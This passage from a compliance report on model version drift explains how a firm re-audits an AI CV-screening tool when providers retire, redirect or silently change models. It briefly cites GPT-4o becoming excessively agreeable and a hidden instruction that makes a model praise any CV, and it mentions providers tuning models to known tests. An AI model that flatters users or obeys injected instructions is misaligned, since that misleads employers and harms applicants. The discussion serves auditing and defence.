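Facchini also examined 43 passages from the public documents and contracts of six companies. None of the contracts guaranteed a stable model or notice of changes, and all allowed the company to change or discontinue its service. One author coded the passages with help from a language model, so nobody knows whether a second person would have coded them the same way. Large customers may negotiate contracts with better terms.

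Notice periods appear instead in documentation, which the companies can edit. The table combines Facchini's findings with the companies' own pages:

| Company | Minimum notice for production models | Recent case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months, to 14 January 2027 |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2.1: 3 months, to 31 May 2026 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 61 days, to 30 November 2026 |
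| Google | None stated | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 3.5 months, to 1 June 2026 |
| Together AI (host) | 2 to 3 weeks | DeepSeek-V3.1: only a removal date, 14 May 2026 |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice instead of six. OpenAI allows itself to give shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but gave no reason for GPT-4.1. The six-month minimum was already in the August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations*, two months before the notice. The case against Mistral is less certain because the six-month rule may be newer than the notice. Mistral deprecated its model on 27 February 2026, and Facchini read the rule in October.

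Mistral has since given even less notice for OCR 4.0, a model that reads text from scanned documents. Its *Changelog* lists the model as deprecated on 29 September 2026 and retired the next day, although the shortest period in its *Model lifecycle policy* is one month. A CV tool that used OCR 4.0 to read scanned CVs would have needed a new text extractor within a day.

Customers who buy access through a cloud platform also have to check that platform's retirement dates. In mid-2026, Microsoft listed the same version of GPT-4.1 for retirement on 14 October, three months before OpenAI's date. Amazon's platform, by contrast, listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic had retired it.

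Even the full notice period may be too short for a repeat audit. The plan for the CV tool gives the outside auditor three months, which is longer than Anthropic's 60 days. The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. In August, OpenAI recommended replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.6 Sol, but by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. A firm that had started testing in August would have had to either finish its tests on the older model or start again.

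### Why providers change models quickly

OpenAI retires models to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose one, and in some cases because fewer customers use them. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company retires models to make room for new ones, and acknowledges that researchers lose access to old models for comparative studies. Providers also compete on price and capability, and every old model they keep running takes up hardware.

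Customers can benefit when a provider changes a model quickly. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. If a provider finds a hidden instruction that makes its model praise any CV, the firm will want a filter immediately, without waiting out a six-month notice period. A sensible contract would require long notice for retirements and redirects but let the provider report urgent security fixes on the day it makes them.

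### Matching a response to an evaluation

Even if the provider publishes a good safety evaluation of its model, the firm still has to know whether the evaluated version is the one that reads its CVs. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined whether outsiders can find this out. It used public documents and ordinary access to the models to score nine providers on 29 questions about topics such as version names, changelogs, model retirement and evaluations.

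The providers scored 44% of the maximum on average, from 22% for Meta to 63% for Cohere. They did better at publishing information than at connecting it to the model in use:

| Practice | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Use version or date identifiers | 9 |
| Publish safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Document an identifier that customers can pin | 5 |
| State which version each alias currently points to | 2 |
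| Name the exact version that they evaluated | 1 |
| Let an outsider match a response to the evaluation of that version | 0 |

Customers request versions with dates in their names, but OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without specifying which dated versions produced them. Anthropic came closest to linking its results to the model customers use by naming the pinned version it had evaluated, but a customer has to trust that the served model, filters and settings are the same.

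One person assigned the scores, and a co-author then checked the evidence for each. The scores cover only what outsiders can verify, so a low score doesn't mean a provider evaluates its models badly.

Terms of service can make independent checks harder. Six of the nine providers either forbid benchmarking or restrict competing uses so broadly that they discourage it. Cohere, which had the highest percentage score, explicitly forbids benchmarking. A firm that tests its own hiring tool is probably safe under most of these terms, but it should get written permission before its outside auditor publishes results about the model.

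### Three triggers for disclosure or re-evaluation

Laws and codes often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining how large that is. Abraham and Bucknall propose three more specific triggers for model providers:

| Trigger | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A score on a set of benchmarks moves beyond a limit, the model refuses different requests, or it gains a dangerous ability | Evaluate the model again |
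| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a limit | Update the documentation |
| Component | The provider changes a filter, a hidden instruction, the routing of requests or another part around the model | Log and disclose the change within a fixed time |

The component trigger would help the CV firm most, because it applies even if nobody has measured an effect. The other two triggers depend on which prompts the provider uses. If a model's treatment of career breaks changed but its answers to general questions stayed the same, neither of those two could apply.

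Abraham and Bucknall give only illustrative limits and warn that providers could tune their models to known tests. They suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones. They expect providers to object to the cost, closer scrutiny and loss of flexibility. No law currently imposes these triggers, but the firm could put a component trigger in its contract with the supplier.

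### Checking which model answered

The simplest way to check a model's identity is to read what the service reports about it. Until recently, OpenAI returned a code called the "system fingerprint" with each response to identify the configuration that produced it. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 of these codes over two months, always with the same prompt and settings. The pinned version of GPT-4.1 that Facchini audited returned 163 different codes, and the most common one appeared in only 8.4% of responses.

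Facchini recommends treating a changed fingerprint as a reason for a new audit. The fingerprint took 163 values in two months, so a firm that followed this advice would never finish auditing. Ristea and Mavroudis compared only the fingerprints, so a new one doesn't show that the model's answers have changed. OpenAI has since deprecated the fingerprint field and left it out of its newer interface.

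A customer can also identify a model by sending test prompts and comparing the answers with earlier ones. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a method that needs only one word fragment per answer. It relies on the fact that language models choose poorly at random. When asked for a random number, for example, each model picks some numbers more often than others, in its own pattern. Such checks cost little and need no help from the provider. They can fail if the provider recognises the test prompts and adapts to them, so Ristea and Mavroudis recommend keeping some prompts secret and changing them over time. *AgentProv* (2026) adds that checks based on the wording of answers become less reliable when a service returns only structured actions, such as "reject" or "invite".

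Some services substitute a different model for the one they advertise. A study by Gao and colleagues, cited in *One Token Is Enough*, audited services offering Meta's Llama models and found that a third deviated from the published version. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow" services that resell access to models and make deceptive claims about which model they provide. The firm can avoid much of this risk by buying access from the developer or an authorised platform.

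Stronger proof has to come from inside the provider's data centre. With cryptographic attestation, the model runs in a protected part of the hardware, which signs each response together with a record of the exact configuration. Any change to the configuration changes the record, so attestation would expose even a change the provider tried to hide. However, it requires suitable hardware, considerable engineering and the provider's participation. Ristea and Mavroudis consider attestation best suited to regulatory decisions. The hosting company Replicate uses a simpler method, identifying each deployed version by a code calculated from its content, but customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names.

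All of these methods can at best establish which model or configuration answered. The firm still has to test how that model treats applicants.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed re-audit dates | A full audit each time, even if nothing has changed | Changes between audits go unnoticed |
| Audits triggered by events | Tests at short notice | No help with changes that nobody announces |
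| Pinned identifier | Almost nothing | Version drift continues, and the provider will eventually retire the model |
| Version record in every response | Storage | The provider writes the record, which may stay the same when behaviour changes |
| Self-hosted weights | Hardware, engineers and security work | Only for models with published weights; the firm has to fix faults itself |
| Audit of a whole model class | Tests on several models | Better at finding the direction of a bias than its size in the current model |
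| Regular test prompts | Some computing time and a few false alarms | Misses small changes and anything the prompts don't cover |
| Model-identity checks | Low for test prompts, high for attestation | No information about fairness |

New York's hiring law sets a fixed schedule of one audit a year. If the model changes at a random time, a yearly audit finds the change six months later on average, after another 4,800 women have applied through the CV tool. Auditing every three months would reduce that number to 1,200, but the firm would pay for four audits a year.

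Self-hosting gives the firm the most control. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its V3.1 model, so a customer who had downloaded them could have kept using the model after Together AI withdrew it. But a firm that hosts its own model has to maintain the servers and defend the model against new attacks, which may be too much for a small company. Renting a published model from a host gives the firm less control, because the host can change how it runs the model. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision it used for each model, a setting that can affect the answers.

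For the CV tool, combining the cheaper remedies makes most sense. The firm can pin the model, log the identifier returned and send the same 200 test CVs every week. Suppose 6% of the recommendations change between runs even when the model stays the same. If the firm investigates whenever 20 or more of the 200 have changed, it will have about one false alarm a year. If a new version raises the share to 12%, the firm has an 84% chance of noticing in the first week. The outside auditor's yearly visit is a backstop for changes that the test CVs miss.

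The weekly test can show that something has changed, but not whether women are worse off. To find that out, the firm has to repeat F-07, the test with 1,000 pairs of CVs, and apply the same pass mark as before. Checking only for a statistically significant difference from the old result would be too lenient, because 1,000 pairs give the firm an 80% chance of detecting only changes of about 3.5 percentage points or more, which is larger than the limit.

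The firm should also use more pairs if it expects to repeat the test often. With 1,000 pairs, the confidence interval is wide enough that a version with no difference between men and women would still fail about 14% of the time. Over four repetitions, the chance of at least one false failure is 45% with 1,000 pairs, but between 1% and 2% with 2,000.

### When the CV tool's model changes

When the model changes, the technical file's tests of the name filter, the text extraction and the access rules remain valid, because those parts belong to the firm. Any result that depends on the model's answers needs to be reviewed. That includes the trial with recruiters, since a new model may make errors that are harder to spot.

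The firm should start testing the successor while the old model is still available, and run both on the same days, so that it can separate the effect of the new model from changes in its own test. This will be harder later. For example, the 21 October 2026 version of Anthropic's interface removed the settings that control randomness, so nobody can repeat an older test on it with the same settings. The firm should also store the old model's answers, because it has to keep the technical file for ten years, whereas GPT-4.1, for example, will have been available for only 21 months when it shuts down.

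A second model that has already passed the main tests would protect the firm if its current model were suddenly withdrawn. Anthropic's Fable models were unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026, and in that time the CV tool would have received about 1,300 applications.

Whether a new model also requires a new conformity assessment depends on the legal test of substantial modification. The table assumes that the firm's original assessment listed model replacements as a planned change and set limits for them:

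| Change | Evidence it invalidates | Tests to repeat | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider announces that it will retire the model | None until the switch; then every result that depends on the model | All acceptance tests on the successor, F-07 on both models, the trial with recruiters | Management and the outside auditor at once; employers before the switch, with new accuracy figures |
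| The firm discovers that the provider has already redirected the name | Every model-dependent result since the date of the redirect | F-07 and the check of summaries first, then the rest; review recent rejections if either fails | Management and employers at once |
| The provider adds a safety filter to the same model | Results on hidden instructions and on incomplete or refused answers | Those tests, the 200 test CVs, and F-07 if the recommendations change | Compliance lead; employers if the results change |
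| The weekly test crosses its limit without any announcement | Uncertain; treat results from before the last normal week as provisional | The 200 test CVs again the same day, then F-07 | Compliance lead; the model provider, with a request for an explanation |
| The firm moves to another host for the same model | Accuracy, fairness and security results from the old host | All acceptance tests, with the new host's default filters and settings | Outside auditor; employers, whose data contracts may require their approval |
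| F-07 fails on the version in use | The claim that the tool meets its fairness limit, and possibly the declaration of conformity | F-07 on new CVs after the correction, and every test that the correction could affect | Management and employers at once; the market surveillance authority if it is a serious incident |
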